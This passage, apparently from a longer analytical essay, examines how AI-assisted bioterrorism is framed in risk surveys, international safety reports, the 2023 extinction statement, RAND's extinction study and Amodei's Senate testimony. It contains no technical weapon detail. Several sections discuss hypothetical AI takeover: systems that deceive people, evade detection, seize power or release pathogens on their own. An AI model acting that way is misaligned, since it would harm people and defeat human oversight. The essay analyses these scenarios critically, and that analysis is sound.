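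But the author stood by the main point about future models, arguing that a chatbot is useful because it is a "cheap domain expert", somewhat like the senior graduate student that newcomers to a laboratory pester with questions. The author asked whether skeptics would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug research or general biology over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons would be different.

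That is a good challenge, and 1a3orn did not take the bet. 1a3orn replied that models might speed up all laboratory work, as Excel does, and that this would probably be good for the world overall. Most of a beginner's laboratory questions are also innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. This is a reasonable objection to singling out open-weight models, but it does little to show that the danger is small.

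They also disagreed about insurance. One commenter had argued that it would be cheap if the risks were demonstrably low. 1a3orn thought the proposal amounted to a ban, and that if the government had required catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, almost none would exist today. Both could be right if the risks were low but no one had shown that they were.

### A more formal version of the criticism

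In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the complaint about missing comparisons into a general method for assessing "marginal risk", the risk that open models add beyond that from existing tools such as closed models or web search. The method has six steps, and only one of the seven misuse studies they examined completed all of them. The Llama study lacked four, including any account of the risk without open models and any evidence that open models increase it.

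They were more generous than 1a3orn. They wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe. That seems right about the MIT exercise too. Some of them worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release open models, so they had a stake in the question.

Measuring marginal risk can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk could add up to a large one if people compare each new model only with the technology just before it. As search engines add language models, a control group with "only the internet" will also have some help from AI.

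Researchers have since run controlled trials, among them *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Some advocates now cite other evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, supports its warning about bioterrorism with tests in which AI systems outscored experts on virology questions. But some writers still cite the classroom exercise. In 2025 Grey and Segerie described it under the words "Empirical studies demonstrate AI enabled biorisks", then reported that a US commission had found no meaningful increase in risk over existing sources of information as of late 2024.

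## Where biological misuse stands in published lists of AI catastrophes

The long survey of possible AI catastrophes that Hendrycks and colleagues published in June 2023 begins with bioterrorism and cites the MIT classroom exercise near the start. Earlier lists of AI risks began with other risks, as do several later ones.

### The Center for AI Safety's overview

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophes into four categories by cause: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, their term for loss of control. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries into dangers that are in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents at the organizations that build AI. Malicious use comes first, and bioterrorism comes first within it, ahead of the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, AI propaganda, and the use of AI to entrench the power of governments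 or companies.

The chapter on malicious use opens with Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, although the weapon was chemical. About two pages on bioterrorism follow, and the chapter's only fictional story is also about bioterrorism.

The authors do not explain this order. They write that some of the catastrophes are more likely than others, but do not rank them. They call the problem of rogue AIs more technical than the other three, and they wrote the paper for a wide audience, so they may have started with the danger that is easiest to picture.

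In the story, a biotechnology startup gives approved researchers an AI model that can design cures, and within weeks the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to engineer a deadly virus and failed "given their lack of expertise". The model designs the virus and gives them step-by-step instructions. The virus then spreads silently for months and kills millions of people.

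Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly kept the story vague so that it would not inspire anyone, but the vagueness also hides the hard parts of carrying out an attack. The group lacks only expertise, so the attack works as soon as the model supplies it. No experiment fails, nobody has to learn a manual skill, and the virus behaves exactly as its designers hoped. The software is also both a biological design tool and a tutor, so the story depends on both risks that Sandbrink distinguished.

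"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also warns that governments might respond to such threats with intense surveillance and an effort to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could lead to a totalitarian regime. Few people who repeat the bioterrorism example mention this warning.

### Is the risk proportional to the number of skilled people?

The overview gives a figure of 30,000 people who can make new pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues also make the strong claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access". They conclude that AI assistants could give the skills to orders of magnitude more people, which would increase the risk by orders of magnitude.

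The expected number of deliberate pandemics is N × m × s, where N is the number of people able to make a pathogen, m is the share of them who try to start a pandemic, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The risk is proportional to N only if m and s stay the same as N grows. But people who gain this ability through AI would probably differ from today's experts in how often they try and how often they succeed.

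Suppose again that AI increases N a hundredfold, to 3 million. The ratios below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on them.

| Newcomers' willingness, compared with experts | Newcomers' success rate, compared with experts | Increase in expected pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 100-fold |
| The same | One hundredth | 2-fold |
| Ten times as high | One hundredth | 11-fold |
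| Ten times as high | The same | About 990-fold |

Beginners with a chatbot would surely fail more often than trained virologists, but Amodei expects beginners to be more willing to try. Nobody has measured either difference, so the increase in risk could be far below or far above a hundredfold. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the risk grows as more people gain the skills, other things being equal, but they have not shown that it grows by orders of magnitude.

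The chapter gives no figure for how many people want to start a pandemic. The closest it comes is a statement, in the section on AI agents, that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 percent of the population. If 3 percent of the 30,000 people able to start a pandemic wanted to, there would already be 900 such people. Attacks are so rare that the real share must be much smaller.

The extremists in their story wanted to kill people long before the leak, and the model changed their ability to do it. This suggests that a better measure of the danger is the number of such groups that lack only knowledge. If there are five in the world, a chatbot with a billion users adds at most five attackers. Counting everyone who gains the skill makes the danger look larger, because nearly all of them would use it for something harmless or not at all.

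The claim could also understate the danger. AI might make today's experts more likely to succeed, and doubling their success rate would double the risk even if no one else gained the skills.

### When biology moved to the front

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published five years earlier, is devoted entirely to misuse, but its main subjects are digital, physical and political security, not biology. Its examples include criminals who train machines to hack and non-state actors who turn consumer drones into weapons.

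*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) sorts the risks of the technology behind chatbots into six areas, drawing on a wide range of sources and its authors' own experience. Malicious use is the fourth area, after others such as misinformation, and none of the six is about biology.

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argues that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. The abstract gives two examples, offensive hacking and strong manipulation skills.

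The Center for AI Safety's overview, which came out a month later, is the earliest of these lists to start with biology. This may be partly because there was more to cite. The overview relies on the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 and the classroom exercise of 2023, both of which came after the lists of 2018 and 2021.

*Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a web page for the Future of Life Institute, also starts with bioweapons and recommends the overview as further reading. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks, keeps the overview's four categories in the same order. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie put biology first among misuse risks in their textbook chapter for the French Center for AI Safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts a list of six catastrophic risks with chemical,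 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apart from Chin, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI Standards Lab, all of these authors wrote for nonprofits or lead one.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database associated with MIT, is one of the largest catalogs of AI risk. According to Grey and Segerie, it covers more than 1,600 risks, collected from many other lists. To sort them, its creators started from the six areas for language models, in a later version that also labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". That scheme predates ChatGPT and has no area for biology. They chose it for reasons unrelated to how bad a risk is: researchers cited it often, it covered common categories, and it had been updated several times.

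The other exception is a series of reports that governments requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government publishes them, but independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write them, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with a short supplement between them, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Biology comes last among the malicious uses in the interim report and both full editions, but first in the supplement.

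| List | Where biology comes | Space | Attacker | Main evidence | How confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Not one of its three domains | – | – | – | – |
| *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* | Not one of its six areas | – | – | – | – |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Not among the examples in its abstract | – | – | – | – |
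| Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 | First | About two pages and a story | Mainly terrorists and "disturbed individuals", more than states | Toxic molecules, classroom exercise | "Could constitute an existential threat" |
| Eisenpress, February 2024 | First | One paragraph, twice as long as the one on cyberattacks | "Malicious actors" | Amodei's testimony, toxic molecules, Llama study | "Already been demonstrated" |
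| Bengio, May 2024 | Last of four malicious uses | About two pages | "Malicious actors" | A few studies with mixed results | No "clear current threat" |
| *The AI risk repository* | Not an area of the scheme it started from | – | – | – | – |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Last of four malicious uses | Nine pages | Novices and experts | Mostly tests of AI models, many by companies | "Growing evidence", but real-world impact "remains unclear" |
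| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | First of five risks | Four paragraphs and a chart | Novices and experts | Company tests, a virology test | "Limited and contested" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Last of four malicious uses | Seven pages | Novices and experts | Tests, plus uplift studies with mixed results | "Substantial uncertainty" |

The order in which risks are listed does not necessarily match the space they get. In the January 2025 edition, biological and chemical attacks come last among the malicious uses but have nine pages, compared with seven for cyberattacks and five each for fake content and the manipulation of public opinion. Grey and Segerie start with biology but give it three pages, compared with eight for attacks on AI systems themselves.

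The section on biology and chemistry shrank to seven pages in 2026, the same length as those on cyberattacks and manipulation. Its share of the chapter on risks still rose from about 9 percent to about 13 percent, because the experts had narrowed the report to "emerging risks" and dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

### Reasons for the order

Chin gives the clearest reason for the choice of risks. The list covers weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because leading AI companies typically test their models for the abilities behind them. This is practical, but it makes the list depend on what the companies chose to test. It does not mean that Chin judged biological weapons to be the most likely or the worst catastrophe.

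Chin also classifies the reach of weapons risks as "internalized", meaning the harm stays mostly with the people directly involved. That could be true of some local attacks, but it fits a pandemic badly. The usual argument for worrying most about pathogens is that they spread to everyone else.

Eisenpress writes that the Future of Life Institute's page does not cover "even the most likely risks", only a few examples "where the danger is already visible". By that standard, cyberattacks should come first, because Eisenpress quotes the US State Department as having seen criminals and hackers working for North Korea and other states try to use AI models to write malicious software. The paragraph on bioweapons reports no comparable attempts. It cites Amodei's forecast to Congress, an experiment on chemicals, a remark that AI could help to plan an attack, and the Llama study's conclusion about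 future models. The statement that the danger has "already been demonstrated" rests mainly on the chemical experiment.

Bengio and colleagues limited their October 2025 supplement to areas with significant new evidence. This explains why they included biology, but not why they put it ahead of cyberattacks, for which they had evidence of real misuse. They do not explain the order of the longer editions either, but it seems to run from harms that people already suffer, such as scams and fake sexual images, to those that researchers know mainly from tests. If so, biology comes last because the evidence is weaker, and its position is a poor guide to how bad an attack could be.

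The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* tries to explain why bioweapons have "taken centre stage in AI safety summits". It says that the materials for chemical and biological weapons are relatively easy to get and information about them is widespread, whereas nuclear materials are very hard to get. This is a good reason to worry more about biological weapons than nuclear ones, but a weaker reason to worry about chatbots, because a chatbot adds less if the information is already widespread. A few pages later, the report calls restricted access to dangerous materials a "key defence", which implies that the materials are not so easy to get.

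In a review of earlier work, Chin remarks that the choice and grouping of catastrophic risks "seem to be fairly subjective", and the history of these lists supports this. Mantas Mazeika wrote the Center for AI Safety's overview with two co-authors, and it lists biology first among malicious uses. He also belonged to the writing group for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, which both list it last.

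### How the international reports describe the risk

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", although future threats were hard to assess and rule out. The few available studies had not clearly shown that chatbots help people obtain pathogens more than the internet does. The section, mildly titled "Dual use science risks", left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little research.

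Eight months later, the section was called "Biological and chemical attacks", and the experts wrote of "growing evidence" that AI lowers some barriers for both novices and experts. They wrote that new language models could produce step-by-step plans better than those of people with a relevant PhD.

The main change in between was OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. In the company's tests, evaluators preferred the model's plans to those of PhD-level experts 72 percent of the time. But OpenAI had not tested whether o1 was useful to novices, and the experts stressed that a novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out. The new wording therefore reflected better test scores, not any known attack or any published trial of novices doing laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

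Members of the writing group for the January 2025 edition had disagreed elsewhere about how to read such evidence. They included Elizabeth Seger, whose paper on open models 1a3orn criticized, and Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had argued that most studies of open models fail to show any added risk. This may be why a qualification closely follows so many of the section's alarming sentences.

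The October 2025 supplement is less consistent. Bengio and colleagues write in the section on biology that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", and that the evidence is "limited and contested". But they write in the summary box at the start of the same chapter that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". This presents the effect as a fact, so an official who reads only the box will come away with the stronger claim.

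In the supplement, an asterisk marks each reference that an AI company published or that has mostly company authors. Bengio and colleagues cite five references for the statement that AI could help people obtain pathogens, simplify procedures and fix laboratory errors, and all five have an asterisk. An official who sees this claim in a report by independent experts could easily take it for an independent finding. The companies may well be right, though, and they can run tests that nobody else can.

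By February 2026, the title had softened again, to "Biological and chemical risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. That was a reasonable precaution, since proof might come only after an attack. Still, the companies' statements do not show that the models would give such help, and repeating them in a report for governments does not change that. The experts are careful to call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and say that it remains hard to tell how much material barriers still hold attackers back.

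They also note that researchers have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones. The January 2025 edition had already criticized assessments for often focusing on the largest disasters, such as pandemics, and overlooking chemical weapons and toxins. These would kill fewer people, but an attacker could use them without making anything contagious.

The 2026 edition leaves open whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. If AI mainly helps experts, the figure of 30,000 would barely change, and the overview's reason for expecting the risk to grow by orders of magnitude would no longer apply. Safeguards aimed at novices would also miss the people who benefit most, many of whom have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot about viruses.

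## The one-sentence extinction statement and its comparison with pandemics

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023, a few weeks before Hendrycks and colleagues published their overview. The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." It is probably the most quoted sentence about AI and pandemics, though it does not mention bioterrorism.

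A nonprofit wrote the statement, but its authority came from the scientists and company heads who signed it. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of its release, and Time's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, headed the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories included Bill Gates, professors who study pandemics, a former UN disarmament chief and the musician Grimes.

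The statement was deliberately short. The Center explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might make this easier. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports a more practical reason from the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who said that the main message can get lost in a longer text and that "people might object to small details".

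Hendrycks had a recent example to learn from, an open letter of March 2023 in which more than 1,000 people asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarks that the 22-word extinction statement has even less nuance, but it does not call for a pause. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement also does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are or who should deal with them.

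### Analogy and mechanism

People who write about AI bring up pandemics for two reasons. Sometimes a pandemic is an analogy for AI, either because the two risks are of similar size or because they need similar institutions. Other times it is the mechanism by which AI, or people using AI, would cause death.

If a statement makes the same point when "pandemics" is replaced with "asteroid impacts", it uses pandemics as an analogy. The Center's statement still makes its point after the change, because governments could also treat AI as a priority alongside asteroid impacts, and the comparison doesn't depend on AI causing a pandemic.

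Early readers took the statement as an analogy. In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, one reader was surprised that the Center had not chosen climate change as a comparison. Another replied that AI is more like biological and nuclear risks, which involve far fewer actors and tend to be more abrupt. That is a reasonable defense of the analogy, but it is hard to reconcile with the bioterrorism argument, which holds that AI is dangerous because it increases the number of actors.

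The test gives clear answers for some sentences and leaves others doubtful:

1. "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19." Hendrycks said this in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), to argue that society should set up institutions before AI catches it off guard. This is an analogy about preparedness.

2. "AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons." This warning from the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, describes a mechanism. A few lines later Sunak raised the possibility of losing control of AI, and quoted the Center's statement in support. His listeners therefore heard about biological weapons as a mechanism and pandemics as an analogy within about a minute.

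3. "Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear war." The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, about the same speech, is an analogy of size. But the statement Sunak quoted is mainly about priority. Two risks can deserve the same urgency although one is far deadlier and the other far more likely.

4. "An existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars". Sunak used this phrase on the day the statement came out, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. It is a harder case, because "like" can mean "similar to" or "for example". He was responding to reports about the statement, so he almost certainly meant the former.

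5. "AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics". This headline, from LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), is the most ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that AI could bring about the same disasters, which would be a mechanism. It descends from the statement, so it is probably a garbled analogy, but a reader who had not seen the statement could not know that.

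6. "Novel bioweapons more lethal than natural pandemics". Hendrycks used these words in an email to a reporter, to describe what malicious people might design with AI. The bioweapons are a mechanism and the natural pandemics are a yardstick for them, so both uses appear in one phrase.

Some texts neither compare AI with pandemics nor describe it as a possible cause of them. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, lists "artificial intelligence and engineered biology" as two separate emerging technologies that could threaten humanity, much as Ord did in his book.

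The Center, as well as the press, contributed to the confusion about size. It headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one people had signed. The statement puts all three dangers in the category of "societal-scale risks", but that category is wide enough to include both extinction and COVID-19, which killed a small fraction of humanity. Meyer thought the damage done by social media could qualify as well.

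On the day of the release, Hendrycks also described malicious use as both an immediate risk and an existential one. In the press release, he listed it among the "immediate AI risks" and contrasted these with the danger that future AIs could pose to human existence. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* notes that the letter did not explain how AI would become an existential threat, and quotes an email in which he gave some examples. The first was malicious people with bioweapons, followed by malicious people releasing a rogue AI, and then a gradual surrender of control to machines.

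Coverage of the statement brought in bioterrorism almost at once to answer a question the statement had left open. The following week, The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported a warning about weapons alongside the comparison with pandemics. A reader could easily come away thinking that hundreds of experts had signed a warning about AI-made plagues.

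### A terrorist with AI's help, or an AI with a pathogen

Even when a pandemic is clearly the mechanism, it could start in two very different ways. A terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI system could release one without any person asking it to.

An attack is malicious use if a person decides to kill, no matter how much of the work the AI does. It is loss of control if the AI system decides to kill, even if people it has paid or deceived do the laboratory work.

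| | Terrorist with AI's help | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to do | Teach, plan or design | Plan the whole attack and get it carried out |
| Who does the physical work | The terrorist | Robots, or people who may not know its purpose |
| Most relevant evidence | Trials of uplift among novices | Tests of whether AI systems deceive people, evade oversight and pursue their own goals |
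| Would it help if chatbots refused dangerous requests? | Yes, if they refused reliably | Very little, because nobody makes a request |

Some protections work against both a terrorist using AI and an AI agent acting alone. DNA synthesis screening could stop an order from either, and clean indoor air protects people whoever releases the pathogen. But a study that finds AI gives novices no uplift doesn't rule out danger from an AI acting alone, and evidence that AI systems deceive their operators doesn't show that they would help a terrorist grow viruses.

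The best-known stories in which an AI itself uses a pathogen date from 2025. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities after robots have taken over much of the economy. Drones then kill the survivors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an escaped AI that spreads an engineered virus, which does not kill everyone at once but makes people more dependent on AI. They offer the story only as an illustration, because they think nobody can predict which method a much smarter system would choose.

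Journalists often conflate the two mechanisms. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a 2026 explainer, rightly separates "humans weaponizing extremely powerful AI" from "humans losing control of it", but a few lines later it describes a rogue AI that could "develop biological or chemical weapons for nefarious actors". It is hard to see why an AI that had escaped human control would make weapons for terrorists.

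In one of the examples Hendrycks gave to CBS, however, malicious use and loss of control overlap. Somebody deliberately releases an AI that tries to harm humanity, which is malicious use. If the AI then chooses a pathogen as the weapon for that person's goal, the case may end as loss of control.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, opens his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* by quoting the Center's statement (misdated to 2024). The article summarizes *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The RAND team studied both as ways AI could kill people, and added climate change.

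The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single such scenario would refute the hypothesis. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilization did not count.

The team found nuclear war the least plausible of the three scenarios. They expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

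If a pathogen reaches a share r of the world's 8 billion people and kills a share f of those it reaches, 8 billion × (1 − r × f) people survive. About 800,000 people survive if it reaches everyone and kills 99.99 percent of them, or if it kills everyone it reaches but misses one person in 10,000. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000 alive, r × f would have to be above 99.9999 percent.

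The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects. They thought reaching everyone would be harder, because some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way. The team concluded that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility". In the article, Vermeer goes a little further and calls pandemics "a plausible extinction threat".

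In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers, since power stations and data centers would soon fail if the people who run them were dead.

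Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

This list shows how different the two mechanisms are. A terrorist who uses a chatbot supplies the motive, carries out the attack, and does not care whether the chatbot still works afterwards. The study is therefore no reason to worry less about bioterrorism. A pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity would mean 80 million deaths, but it would not count as extinction under the team's definition. *AI 2027*, by contrast, does address the problems of maintenance and isolated survivors, with robots and drones, though such machines may not exist in time.

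### Objections to the RAND study

The fullest reply is *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers. Its main objection is that the RAND team tested whether an AI could kill everyone, when the team should have tested whether it could seize power. Once in control, the Observatory argues, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, so the Observatory calculates that the deaths of about 0.01 percent of the population were enough.

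The argument is good, but the Dutch example supports it poorly. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so the bombing alone does not show how little killing it takes to gain control. The point about time is much stronger. In the RAND scenarios, people hide and the AI has to hunt for them while its own power supply fails. An AI that already governed people could have them maintain its machines for as long as it needed them. Hinton suggested something similar in 2023, when he said that such systems might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running".

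The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that occurred to three researchers. This is a fair criticism of the study's design, because although one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, failing to find one among three is very weak evidence for it. Still, the objection alone proves nothing, and one reader replied that the Observatory "could have done with a concrete example". Another defended RAND's narrow scope as deliberate and accused the Observatory of shifting the argument from extinction to loss of control.

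The disagreement about pathogens is narrower. The RAND team thought that an AI would need capable robots or human help to spread a disease. The Observatory answers that it could hire or persuade people to help. The reader who defended RAND's scope partly agreed, and thought that existing drones were probably good enough. The Observatory also points to a passage where the RAND team calls it plausible that various human actors could attack with a novel pathogen in the future. That finding is about human attackers rather than AI, and is arguably the more urgent of the two.

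Moon, the mathematician on the team, has since worked on something closer to what the Observatory wanted. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes his and Benjamin Boudreaux's model of how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own choices. Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose this ability. A pandemic would be such a moment, which is one reason it is a poor comparison for this risk.

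### What the signatories gained and lost

The statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, so people with different worries could sign it together. Hinton warned that machines would learn to manipulate people, and said that even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Bengio told the Associated Press that his main concerns were disinformation, cyberattacks and the destabilization of democracies. Hendrycks named bioweapons first. If the statement had named one route to extinction, each of them would have had a reason to hesitate, and critics could have attacked that route instead of the general claim.

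The omission was also defensible, because someone can have good reason to expect a much stronger opponent to win without knowing how. The philosopher John Hawthorne and coauthors analyze an argument for extinction that doesn't specify a weapon. It has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

Sunak quickly shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". One signatory commented under *Statement on AI Extinction* that they now include the text and some of the signatories' names in almost every talk they give to officials, business leaders and charities.

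But the signatories gave up the chance to say what they wanted anyone to do. Screening DNA orders is a sensible response to a terrorist with a chatbot, but much less useful against an AI that takes over through persuasion. Because the statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction, a government cannot tell from it which of these threats to prepare for. Meyer suspected that this vagueness suited the companies, since the statement made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. That may be too cynical about some of the signatories, but the text does not rule it out.

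They also lost control over how others explained the risk. Reporters still had to tell readers how AI might kill them, and bioweapons were a ready answer, partly because they are easy to picture. The same thing happened in September 2026, when the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had not told ordinary people what to do about it, and Axios gave bioweapons as an example of how it could happen.

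Some supporters noticed a weakness in the comparison. Another commenter on the forum post objected that nuclear war does not belong "alongside" AI because it cannot cause extinction, while engineered pandemics might one day be able to. The RAND team reached much the same view of both risks two years later.

Unlike the one-sentence extinction statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, organized by the Future of Life Institute, proposes a specific remedy. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Like the extinction statement, it does not specify how AI would cause extinction, and it does not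 use a comparison with pandemics to support the ban.

The superintelligence statement asked for something specific, and that changed who signed. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after the release. Hinton and Bengio were again near the top, this time with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were prominent on the 2023 list, were not among the leading names.

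## Bioweapons in testimony to the US Congress, 2023–2024

On July 25, 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement came out, three of its signatories testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. They were Dario Amodei, who spoke for his company, Anthropic, and two computer science professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The statement had not said how or when AI might kill large numbers of people. Amodei told the senators that it might do so through biological attacks in two to three years.

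### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy were short-term risks. AI systems that might threaten humanity by acting on their own were a long-term risk. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term, when people might misuse AI "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". He made four claims about it:

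1. Some steps in turning biology into a weapon require expert knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The AI systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. In two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" of AI systems filling in all the missing pieces, unless somebody put appropriate safeguards in place.
4. That could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

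The second claim comes from a six-month study that Anthropic did with biosecurity experts. Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He wrote that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". He was right to leave out the details, because a list of the steps chatbots can help with would be an information hazard. But he could safely have said how many steps the experts tested, how many the AI got right, and how the experts had established that the answers were not online. Without that information, the senators could not tell whether the effect was small or large. Anthropic called the advantage over the internet "likely small today" in its public account of such testing, but Amodei did not repeat this to the senators.

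Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation", but the only trend he quantified was growth in the inputs to AI systems. He roughly measures a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips grows two- to fivefold a year, their speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithms become about twice as efficient every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year, or 32-fold over two years at the slow end and 8,000-fold over three years at the fast end.

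A model with 32 times the resources will surely know more biology. To find out how many more of the missing steps it could fill in, Anthropic would have had to test older and newer models on the same steps. Amodei did not say whether it had, so the senators could not tell how much of his forecast was based on measurement and how much on judgment. The forecast may still have been sensible, because chatbots were improving fast and it would have been worse to assume that they were about to stop.

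The last claim depends on how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back. When he spoke, Amodei called expertise only "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks".

He was less careful about the forecast itself. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he left out the condition about safeguards in his opening statement. He later said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is a stronger claim than saying there is a substantial risk. At the end of the hearing, he urged Congress to "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained AI systems by then.

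The missing condition matters when checking the forecast. If no AI-assisted attack had occurred by the end of July 2026, Amodei might have been wrong about the technology, or the safeguards might have worked, or hardly anyone might have tried. The controlled trials that researchers have since run are a better test.

Amodei thought the biological risk was urgent, but he was open that starting with it was also a way to get rules started. He thought long-term risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle easily, and suggested starting with nearer dangers that would "serve as practice" for the long-term ones. He told the senators that a system of tests could be a "scaffolding" for dealing with many other worries about AI. This reasoning makes more sense for testing than for safeguards. A government that can require one kind of test can add others, but a chatbot that refuses to help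 terrorists does very little about an AI that acts on its own.

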